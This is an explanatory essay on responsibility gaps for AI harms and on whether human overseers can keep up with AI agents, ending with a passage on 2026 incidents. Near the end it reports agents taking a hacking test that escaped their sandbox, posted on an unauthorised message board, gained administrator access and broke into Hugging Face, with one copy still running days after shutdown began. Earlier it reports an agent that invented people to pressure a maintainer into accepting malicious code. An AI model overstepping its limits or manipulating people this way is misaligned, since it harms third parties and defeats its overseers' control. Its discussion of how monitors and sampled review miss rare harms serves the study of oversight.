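The manufacturer could, however, have predicted that some people would wait too long, and it could have added a rule that sends the next lift to anyone who has waited five minutes. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge of this kind because it doesn't guarantee that the machine will make no errors. But people can deserve blame without having been able to predict the details, as when a man fires a gun into a crowd without knowing whom he will hit. In a footnote, Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he calls this "a different point", while several of his critics think it is the main point.

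The third premise also needs some updating. Many of today's language models keep the same weights after release, so their developers can at least test the version that customers will use. But an agent with fixed weights still meets situations that nobody tested.

### Sparrow's argument about weapons

Sparrow (2007) uses a similar argument in *Killer Robots* to conclude that armies shouldn't use fully autonomous weapons. He starts from the principle that killing in war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths, and he says that an army that ignores this principle treats its enemies like vermin.

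Sparrow imagines an AI-directed aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft hasn't mistaken its target. Its AI might have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow considers whom to charge when an AI is in control.

The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people. The more the weapon learns for itself, the more their responsibility for its actions resembles that of parents whose children have grown up and left home.

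The commanding officer is a better candidate for blame. Officers who order long-range shelling know that some shells will miss, and they answer for the people those shells kill. Sparrow accepts this comparison for the weapons that existed when he wrote. But a shell doesn't choose its target, and he thinks it becomes unfair to punish the officer for a weapon's choice once the weapon really makes one.

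The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that people can punish a machine only if it can suffer in a way that would make them feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. An army with such machines would have to care about their deaths as it cares about its soldiers' deaths, which would undermine the reason for building them, to spare soldiers.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make too many of their own decisions for their commanders to control them but understand too little to be responsible themselves. The comparison partly undermines his argument, because commanders can be held accountable for using child soldiers. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of recruiting children under 15 and using them to fight, without having to decide whether he had controlled what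 any particular child did. Sparrow could reply that the court convicted Lubanga for using the children, not for each person they killed, and that the families of the dead are owed more than that.

Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that armies already have a way to assign responsibility for what autonomous weapons do, because the chain of command divides it among people at different levels. For example, the general who approved a weapon might be responsible for its known faults, and the officer who launched it might be responsible for sending it where soldiers were likely to surrender.

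### Four gaps

People who argue about a responsibility gap often mean different things by "responsibility". *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four kinds of responsibility that may be missing. The table applies them to the heating system that turned off the boiler on the coldest night of the year, but with a city council as the landlord.

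| Gap | What is missing | The heating system |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Everybody took reasonable care, and nobody could have foreseen the flood |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to others | The caretaker can't tell the tenant why her heating went off |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to the public | The council refers questions to a contractor, which says its software is a trade secret |
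| Active responsibility | People who know they have a duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to do it | The engineers worked on saving gas, and none of them thought frost was their concern |

Matthias and Sparrow write mainly about culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that large organisations produced gaps in culpability long before machines could learn, because so many people contributed a little to each outcome. They also argue that explainable AI would not close all the gaps. Experts might be able to explain a system's decision months after an accident that nobody could have foreseen, and a company can keep even a simple program secret.

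### Blame for the decision to deploy

People who can't predict what a machine will do may still know that it is unpredictable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission can be to blame if it kills civilians, and so can a manager who puts a car on public roads knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough. They consider it more controversial to blame the developers, who have less power over such decisions.

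This reply closes much of the culpability gap. It also makes Matthias's third premise count against the people who deploy the machine, since the harder the machine is to predict, the more they need a good reason to use it. But the reply applies only when deploying the machine was unreasonable. Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people in a city next year and self-driving cars would kill 40. A manager who replaces the drivers with the cars does nothing wrong, yet 40 people die, perhaps including some whom human drivers would not have killed.

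Some philosophers accept that sometimes no one is to blame for harm an AI system causes. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took all reasonable precautions, and society tolerates that. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some such culpability gaps are acceptable, but reply that it is still unclear what counts as reasonable care for AI. If technical experts set the standard, they may sincerely believe they have met it when the public would disagree. Courts used to rely almost entirely on other doctors' opinions to judge medical negligence, but have moved away from this, partly because a profession's standards may favour its own members.

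It is also unclear how much blame a bad decision to deploy deserves. Suppose two companies release identical agents after the same poor testing, and only one of the agents causes a death. Neither company controlled which agent that would be. If people are to blame only for what they control, the companies are equally to blame, but most of us would blame the company whose agent caused the death more. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this problem famous in 1976 under the name "moral luck", and philosophers still disagree about it. Regulators don't have to settle it, because they can punish both companies for taking the risk.

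### Denying that there is a gap

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, the philosopher Daniel Tigard argues that harm caused by machines leaves no gap in responsibility. John Danaher summarises the argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. If we can trace responsibility for the harm to a human being, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine isn't a suitable target for blame either, then nobody deserves blame and it is a mistake to look for a culprit. When lightning kills a farmer, for example, people don't see the lack of anyone to blame as a responsibility gap.

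Tigard is right about culpability, since blame can be missing only if somebody deserves it. But people built the heating system, chose to install it and saved money with it, so the tenant can reasonably expect an explanation from her landlord, whereas the farmer's widow doesn't expect one from a cloud. Tigard's argument therefore removes the culpability gap but leaves both accountability gaps open. He does take the need for answers seriously, and writes in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* that when someone can't understand or respond to our demands in the usual way, we adjust how we deal with them.

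Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant partly agree with him in *Find the Gap*. They point out that people also routinely act without full knowledge or control, so if this removed responsibility, hardly anybody would be responsible for anything. They think holding people responsible is justified because it helps make them more responsible. On this view, it could make sense to hold a developer responsible for a surprise if its engineers would then look harder for the next one and so help close the active responsibility gap. But useful blame can still be unfair. A teacher who punishes a whole class for one pupil's prank may get better behaviour and still wrong the other pupils.

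Danaher thinks a responsibility gap may sometimes be welcome. A doctor who has to decide which of two patients gets the last ventilator may feel guilty whatever she does, and letting a machine decide could spare her that. But the family of the patient who didn't get the ventilator would still want to know how the machine decided.

### Accepting responsibility without fault

People can also take on responsibility that nobody could have forced on them. When Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, the British foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, resigned, although an official inquiry later found that the government wasn't to blame for the invasion. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* proposes that the people who design or use medical AI systems likewise take on responsibility for harm that nobody would otherwise be responsible for. Avoiding such systems could be worse for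 patients if the systems make fewer mistakes than doctors.

A doctor who accepts responsibility for a diagnostic system could promise in advance to tell patients about its errors, arrange further treatment, report the fault and reconsider whether to keep using it. She can do all this without any control over its diagnoses. If she can find out enough to explain what happened, her promise closes the moral accountability gap, and an official who makes a similar promise can help to close the public accountability gap. But these promises don't close the culpability gap, because volunteering to take responsibility doesn't make someone guilty. Strict liability gets the victim compensated, but it doesn't close the culpability gap either.

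The doctor should be free to refuse these duties. Otherwise, a hospital might write them into the contracts of junior doctors who had no say in buying the system.

### Tracking and tracing

Engineers can also try to make sure in advance that somebody will be in a position to answer. This is the idea behind meaningful human control, a phrase that came from the debate about autonomous weapons. In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it, which Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, explain for developers:

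- **Tracking:** the system, including the people who work with it, responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or uses the system properly understands both how it works and what is morally at stake.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare tracking to a thermometer, in which the mercury responds to temperature and not to humidity. The heating system failed this condition because it responded to the price of gas and not to the tenant's need for warmth. The tracing condition requires one person to understand both what the tenants needed and how the software worked. The system also failed this condition if the landlord knew what the tenants needed but not how the software worked, while the developer knew how the software worked but never thought about the tenants.

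Neither condition requires anyone to be operating the system. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that a driverless car could meet both without a supervisor if it had its own lane, clear signs and fairly predictable traffic. But a person with a stop button doesn't meet the tracing condition if she doesn't know when to press it. A weakness of the tracking condition is that it doesn't determine how much weight a designer should give to each person's reasons when they conflict, as when the landlord wants a lower bill and the tenant wants a warm flat.

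Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues use these conditions to derive four properties that are more practical. One of their examples is an AI system that scores video interviews with job applicants.

1. Developers define the situations in which the system may act on moral as well as technical grounds. Software may be able to score an applicant's tone of voice, but perhaps it shouldn't.
2. The people and the system work with compatible pictures of the task, so that "teamwork" means the same to the employer, the applicants and the software.
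3. Nobody has more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A manager who signs off every score without looking at the applicants has the authority to decide but may lack the ability.
4. Records link what the system does to human decisions, and the people who make those decisions know at the time that they are responsible for them.

Without the third property, a company could meet the tracing condition by teaching one employee how the system works and what harm it can do, and then blame her for everything even though she never had the power to change the system. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that the moral limits in the first property will remain blurred. Their examples are hypothetical, so they don't show how well real systems could meet the properties.

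### Keeping systems correctable

Even a well-informed designer will miss some consequences of a design. In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, van de Poel (2023) gives three reasons: the designers may have been careless, they may have lacked knowledge that nobody could reasonably have had, or the outcome may still have been open because it depended on what people and the system would do later. Taking more care addresses only the first, and van de Poel thinks AI systems that adapt to their surroundings are especially prone to the other two.

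He therefore wants people to be able to correct these systems after release. He proposes "meta-values", requirements for how a system may change over time, including transparency and reversibility. For example, a system could store copies of itself so that people can restore an earlier version. He doesn't require that people be able to undo everything the system has done, which would be unrealistic.

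Some researchers would rather give machines their own moral reasoning to keep them within limits without human help. Van de Poel expects this to make the systems more complex and so cause more surprises. He also notes that engineers often make a product safer by restricting what people can do with it, as with a chain saw that runs only when the user has both hands on it. He approves of this for chain saws, but people can correct an AI system only if its designers leave them room to intervene, even though someone may misuse that freedom.

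His proposal helps with active responsibility because it gives developers something definite to do about harms they can't yet identify. It also affects what they can be blamed for. The developer of the heating system may not have been able to foresee the flood, but it could foresee that something would eventually go wrong, and it decided whether anyone could then restore an earlier version. If the developer made restoring one impossible, the control condition doesn't excuse it. However, this does little for the first victim, because restoring the software doesn't undo the flood damage to the tenant's flat.

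### The moral crumple zone

When a complicated system fails, people often blame whoever was nearest. Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in her article *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator who had little control takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

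One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had hardly practised, and they stalled the aircraft. Elish argues that "pilot error" is too simple an explanation, because automation helped create the conditions for their mistakes.

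*Care ethics and the transformation of care* discusses robots that look after people. It warns that when designers, clinicians and institutions share responsibility, nobody in particular may feel that a patient's needs are their concern.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at about 44 miles an hour as Elaine Herzberg walked across the road with a bicycle at night, away from any pedestrian crossing. The car hit and killed her. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it never correctly predicted her path.

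The software identified an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in such cases, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. The car began to slow down and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that she had been looking at her phone for about a third of the trip and looked up about a second before impact. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down.

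It also found a good deal wrong at Uber:

- The software wasn't designed to expect pedestrians away from crossings.
- Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the car drove itself. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, its system avoided the pedestrian in 17.
- A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one.
- Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings.

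The investigators listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023, and the judge gave her three years' probation.

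Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise the idea of control behind the charge against Vasquez. The car would have responded if she had acted, so the authorities treated her as the person in control. But Uber had decided to test technology on public roads before it was safe, and Arizona had allowed this to attract technology companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Uber and Arizona both seem to deserve some blame, and that both owed Herzberg's family and the public an explanation.

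The crash is only partly an example of a moral crumple zone. Vasquez could have put her phone away, so the control condition doesn't excuse her. But people find it hard to keep watching a machine that seldom requires intervention, and Uber could have allowed for that by adding a second operator or leaving the Volvo's automatic emergency braking on. She was the only person to face criminal charges, although people at Uber controlled more of the causes than she did.

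It wasn't the kind of case that worried Matthias, either, because there were plenty of people to blame. People had decided beforehand on the one-second wait, the disabled brakes and the smaller crew, and investigators could find those decisions.

### Which kinds of accountability need control

People are to blame only if they had some control, but control over an earlier decision can be enough. A company that couldn't have stopped its AI agent when it caused harm may still be to blame for releasing it. If the release was reasonable and the company took proper care, nobody is to blame for any harm that still happens.

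Explaining what happened doesn't require control over it. A new chief executive, for example, may have to explain an accident that happened before she joined the company. *Between Hammer and Terminator* (Sileno and Zurek, 2023) distinguishes the person who brings about an action from the person who has to justify it and the person who takes the blame, and notes that in a company these are often different people. The person who has to justify the action needs records and enough understanding of the system to interpret them.

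Active responsibility requires control over what happens next. Someone who can't change, restrict or withdraw the system can hardly have a duty to make it safe, though she may have a duty to warn people who can. She can still pay compensation without that control, if she has the money.

So even if Matthias is right, he has shown a gap only in blame, not in the other kinds of accountability. A company whose agent surprised everyone still has to explain what happened and repair what it can. If it says nobody could have controlled the agent, it also has to say when it knew this and why it released the agent anyway.

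## Whether human overseers can keep up with advanced AI

Companies that can't prove an AI agent is safe often promise that a person checks it. That promise can substitute for proof only if the person notices a harmful action among many harmless ones, understands it well enough to act, and has the power to stop it in time. Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to make such oversight possible. Psychologists were studying whether people can do this long before language models existed.

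### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about factories and aircraft cockpits, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers who think human operators are unreliable automate whatever they know how to automate. This removes the easy work and leaves the operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Operators who only monitor an automated plant lose the practice they need to take over from it. Practised operators change a setting with a few small adjustments, and the plant moves smoothly to its new state. Operators who have spent a year watching a screen tend to overshoot, and then can't tell whether the plant is misbehaving or they have misjudged it. Yet they take over only when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual. They also need to know what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by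 hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but operators responding to an alarm don't have that time.

Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Experiments from the 1940s onwards showed that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Engineers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Some managers made operators write down the readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

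Bainbridge's most serious point is that the operator has "an impossible task" if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than he does. He can't check those decisions one by one, so he can only ask whether they look acceptable, using the same judgement that the company thought inadequate.

Bainbridge's paper is a short argument based on other people's studies. Aviation shows that the difficulties it describes can be managed. Airliners became far safer as they became more automated, partly because pilots regularly practise emergencies in simulators. Bainbridge also recommended simulators, along with a period of manual control in each shift. She warned that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. For failures that unfold within seconds, she thought only an automatic response would work.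 If engineers couldn't make one reliable and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant.

### Experiments on people who check AI

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and overlook evidence against it. Programmers who work with AI agents are good subjects for studying this bias because researchers can hide a mistake in code the agent wrote and see who finds it.

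Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people a coding agent and six short programming tasks each. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it failed an automatic check, with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two it passed the check but contained a hidden mistake, such as ignoring refunds when adding up a customer's charges. The researchers had told the participants that the check covered only basic functions.

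The participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden mistakes for which there were results. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The programmers did at least one check beyond the compulsory one in 65 of the 71 tasks, so laziness alone doesn't explain the mistakes they missed. But often the extra check was a general one, such as asking the agent to look over its own work. In only 35 tasks did they run a test that could expose the mistake, and in five of those they had the evidence on the screen and didn't see what it meant. Skill helped, with beginners fixing 17% of the hidden mistakes and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. One person interviewed beforehand said her own coding was "getting rusty" because AI now wrote everything, as Bainbridge would have predicted.

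The 28 out of 71 result depends on which mistakes were tested, so it isn't a general rate at which people catch errors. Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The tasks were also short and had no real consequences, which may have made people careless. On the other hand, a third of the tasks contained a hidden mistake, while someone who supervises a good agent might go weeks without meeting one. People may be less likely to catch a mistake after seeing correct work. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the difference may not hold in a larger study.

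Doctors have the same trouble. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All the doctors had trained in using AI and could ignore its advice. One group received advice containing errors, and the other received error-free advice. The trial enrolled 44 people, according to *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* on the listing site DecenTrialz. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a talk notice from the Saudi university KAUST, gives what appears to be the trial's result, that confident but wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points.

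The notice compares these doctors with colleagues who had no AI, but the trial's own summary compares them with colleagues who had correct advice. If the summary is right, part of the 14 points may come from the loss of good advice rather than from bad advice misleading doctors.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. On mammograms with wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. These figures can't be applied directly to a clinic, because there was no real AI and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time.

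Evidence from ordinary practice is more encouraging. In the trial behind *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a chatbot interviewed some patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers tried to tell from the doctors' notes which patients had used the chatbot, and did hardly better than chance. So the doctors don't seem to have copied its assessments, though the trial doesn't show whether they would have caught a wrong one.

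Checking an AI's output also takes work. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports that AI help with understanding code increased programmers' workload, regardless of their experience or the code's length, because they had to both read the code and judge the AI's explanation of it. A company that counts on AI to save staff time may not have set aside time for this checking.

### Rules that require an overseer

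Many laws and official policies require a person to review the results of risky algorithms. Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 of these policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). According to *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), he found that such policies work as rubber stamps in practice.

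Green also argues that these rules can do harm by making a flawed system look acceptable. Suppose a city wants to use an unreliable algorithm to detect benefit fraud. Critics object, and the city replies that a caseworker will make every final decision. This makes the objection less persuasive, although nobody has improved the algorithm or checked whether caseworkers can spot its mistakes. When it wrongly accuses someone, the city can also blame the caseworker, as companies often blame operators. Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and then produce evidence that people can oversee it as proposed.

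Some lawmakers have come to partly agree with him. In September 2026 a committee of the British Parliament wrote that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes this and adds an engineer's condition, that the reviewer must have permission and practical power to act on her own judgement in the time available.

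Better procedures can also help. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* mentions experiments in which people who had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's relied on the AI less when it was wrong. They also liked and trusted this arrangement less, so a company that asks its staff which system they prefer will probably choose the worse one.

The usual reply to Green is that people can oversee a system without approving every action. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approving each step of an agent that plans and acts over a long task is "impossible by construction", so the kind of oversight should depend on the stakes. People should approve the system as a whole and monitor it while it runs, but decide individual cases only above a certain value or where the people affected are vulnerable. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes that software call in a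 person at preset points and when it detects something unusual, such as steadily rising costs.

This works well for the agent that pays a company's bills, because most bills are routine. It works less well for the benefits office, because an accusation of fraud is never routine for the person accused. It also depends on someone choosing the right moments to ask for approval. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends saving approval requests for actions with serious consequences, but says nobody has settled how many requests is right. People approve mechanically when there are too many, and when there are too few, a request may arrive after a step that nobody can undo. However many there are, a request that reads only "allow this action?" is little use if the person can't see what she is allowing.

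### Ten thousand actions a day

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and a careful review of one takes two minutes. Reviewing them all would take about 333 hours a day. If a reviewer can concentrate for six hours a day, which is generous by Bainbridge's standards, the company needs 56 reviewers, and few companies would buy agents that required so many.

Suppose instead that it employs five reviewers, who can check 900 actions a day, or 9% of the total, chosen at random. This works well for finding common mistakes. If 2% of payments went to the wrong account, the reviewers would see about 18 of them every day and could tell whether a fix had worked.

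It is a poor way to find rare ones. Suppose one action in 100,000 is seriously harmful, so the agents do something harmful about once every ten days. The table compares three methods, assuming reviewers recognise every harmful action they look at.

| Method | Review time per day | Harmful actions reviewed | Average time between catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 333 hours | All | 10 days |
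| Review 9% at random | 30 hours | 9% | 111 days |
| Review what a machine flags (90% of harmful actions, 1% of harmless ones) | 3.3 hours | 90% | 11 days |

Reviewers checking a random sample would miss ten harmful actions for each one they saw. If they also recognised only 39% of the harmful actions they looked at, the same share as for hidden mistakes in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, they would catch one about every 280 days. A day with no harmful actions in the sample is only weak reassurance, because there could still be about 30 among the 10,000.

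Sampling also usually happens after the action, so it can't prevent harm unless the company delays actions until the sample is reviewed. It can also miss harm that is visible only across several actions. If an agent makes eleven payments of £9,000 to one fraudster, each may look normal, and the chance that a 9% sample includes at least two of them is about one in four.

Machine checking looks much better in the table, and any company with this many agents will need it. But reviewers now see about 1,100 false alarms for every real one, so they will learn to expect flags to be false. Airport screeners have the same problem with weapons in luggage. Their X-ray machines insert images of weapons into pictures of real bags and notify the screener afterwards, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many weapons they miss. Bainbridge warned against keeping operators alert by making the computer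 fail more often, because they would stop trusting it. Planted test cases avoid that problem if reviewers know that some cases are planted.

The 90% in the table is an assumption, and it may be optimistic. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters in September 2026 that the AI tools investigators used to review agents' records after that summer's break-ins were "super, super unreliable" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). A checker may also share the agent's weaknesses. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

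People sometimes catch what automated systems miss. *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown* (Neely, 2026) describes a test by the same institute in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer stopped it. Neely concludes that approvers need information that doesn't come from the agent. For the bill-paying agent, that could mean comparing an invoice with the warehouse's record of what arrived rather than with the agent's summary of the order.

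### A person who can say no

Even a reviewer who spots the problem may be unable to do anything about it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) focuses on this difficulty. It distinguishes technical control, which is whether anyone could monitor and stop a system, from institutional control, which is whether particular people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so.

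Under this definition, people control a system only if at least one of them can spot a serious problem, contest the decision, halt the system and undo the result. That person must also stand to lose something by failing to act. If nobody could reverse a decision, someone must be able to prevent it. An outside evaluator who can publish a warning but can't halt a release can only spot problems and contest decisions. An engineer with access to the off switch can halt the system, but she may not have been told enough to use it.

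The last condition is the most unusual. In most companies, an employee who halts a profitable system over a false alarm suffers for it at once, while one who lets it run suffers only if it goes wrong and somebody traces the decision to her. To change both incentives, Rosenbacke and colleagues would record who made each important decision, who objected and what happened to the objection. They would also protect objectors, as Toyota does by letting any worker stop the production line without punishment.

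They apply the same idea to agents that people have set running and forgotten. Each agent would have a named owner, who would write down its purpose in one line and give it only the permissions it needs for that. The agent would switch off on a set date unless somebody extended it. This takes little effort, and it would have helped the company whose bill-paying agent had standing orders at several banks and whose only employee with the passwords had left.

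One proposal would place a team of supervisors inside each company that builds the most capable models, with the power to stop certain steps, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability. All the companies would pay into a shared fund for the supervisors, so that no company could stop paying one who disagreed with it. The proposal is based on bank supervision, which its proponents admit has failed. The Swiss regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers over it, but did not use the strongest of them before the bank collapsed in 2023.

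Giving someone a lot to lose can backfire. Surgeons whose death rates are public can improve them by refusing the sickest patients, and an overseer might likewise choose whatever is easiest to defend. A named overseer is also easy to scapegoat. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore judge her on whether she disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings, not on how things turned out. This reduces the danger, but after a disaster the public may not care how well she documented her decisions. They offer precedents from other fields, not a trial at an AI company, and three of the four disclose that they work on tools for reviewing such decisions.

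The proposal also assumes that the switch works. When a system acts too fast for anyone to respond, Rosenbacke and colleagues treat letting it run as a decision to give up control, and they propose that two people should have to authorise that decision beforehand.

### The school in Minab

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, Palantir's Maven, a military targeting system that uses AI, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, even though a person reportedly had the final say. These figures are from Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

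Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

The causes are in dispute. Press reports citing American officials attribute the failure to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

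Each explanation would mean that oversight failed in a different way. If the intelligence was out of date, the person who approved the strike may have checked the file carefully and still missed the error, because she needed a recent photograph from another source to find it. If officers ignored warnings, someone detected the problem but couldn't get the strike stopped. If people relied too much on AI, they may have had the information and authority to stop the strike but not used them. Having a human make the final decision would not have been enough in any of these cases.

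A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that average doesn't establish how long anyone spent reviewing the school before approving it as a target. A team of 125 analysts could spend an hour on each target in a single eight-hour shift, and planners may have examined many of the targets before the war began. Investigators would need to know how long someone spent reviewing the school and what was on the screen.

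### Time to build and time to check

Oversight can also fall behind over months. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that AI companies publish two figures for each new model generation. The first is the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second is the time an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose contents were fixed in advance.

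Suppose a company builds a new model every two months and has one team that needs three months to check each one. The first model is ready at the end of month 2, and the team finishes checking it at the end of month 5, when the second model has already been waiting for a month. The sixth model is ready at the end of month 12, but its review isn't finished until the end of month 20, when the company is completing its tenth. A second review team would stop the delay from growing, but each review would still end a month after the next model was ready.

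Rosenbacke and colleagues call unfinished checking of this kind "review debt". They treat the two figures as a warning and don't claim that people lose control as soon as checking takes longer than building. The length of a review doesn't determine its quality. It matters more whether a company starts the next model before it has dealt with what it found in the last one. Engineers can also detect a problem before they understand it. OpenAI's engineers saw signs of trouble in May 2026 that they understood only in July.

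A company could publish both figures now without slowing down or revealing how its models work. It could also make the figures look better by starting the first clock late or by defining the review so narrowly that it ends early, and Rosenbacke and colleagues expect companies to try. They eventually want an independent supervisor to do the timing. Until one exists, each company would publish its definitions with the figures and state in advance which checks it must finish before taking the next step.

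## What the 2026 security incidents show about control and fault

OpenAI's staff first saw the trouble in May 2026, and it ended in July, when the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. People on both sides of the debate over whether anyone can control AI cite this break-in as evidence, so it matters who knew what, and when.

Most of the public evidence comes from two documents published on 26 August. OpenAI wrote a technical report, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment, but OpenAI chose the dates and could remove non-public information. The questions agreed for the investigation did not cover whether the safeguards had worked or how well OpenAI had responded.

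Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under investigation as 7 to 13 July. The official period began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts that METR read date from 7 July or later. The account of what staff knew in May and June therefore depends on OpenAI's own statements. The investigators also needed AI to review more than a thousand very long transcripts. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

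### From the first warning to the shutdown

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. In the test, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking so that it could measure what the models could do without them. It relied on a sandbox to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

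| Date (2026) | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent was using an unauthorised message board, and there were cases of forbidden internet access | Nobody stopped the work |
| 27 June | A security alarm led responders to agents taking the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5–6 July | Agents had gained administrator access to an internal service | Staff rebuilt the service and closed the routes they knew about |
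| 7 July | The repairs were in place | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in by AI agents of unknown origin | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alarm led to evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible | Staff stopped the test and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | The link to OpenAI was clear | OpenAI told the public |
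| 23–29 July | One copy from the same model family was still running | OpenAI shut down the family on the 23rd, stopped all training and use of the main model on the 25th, and shut down the last copy on the 29th |

The accounts agree on this order, with two discrepancies. OpenAI's public summary lists the rebuilding of the service under 8 July, while its technical report and METR both put it on 6 July. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) includes a later chronology that mentions 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages in its entry for 27 June. METR counted them between 8 and 13 July, so the staff who let the test continue in June had not seen them.

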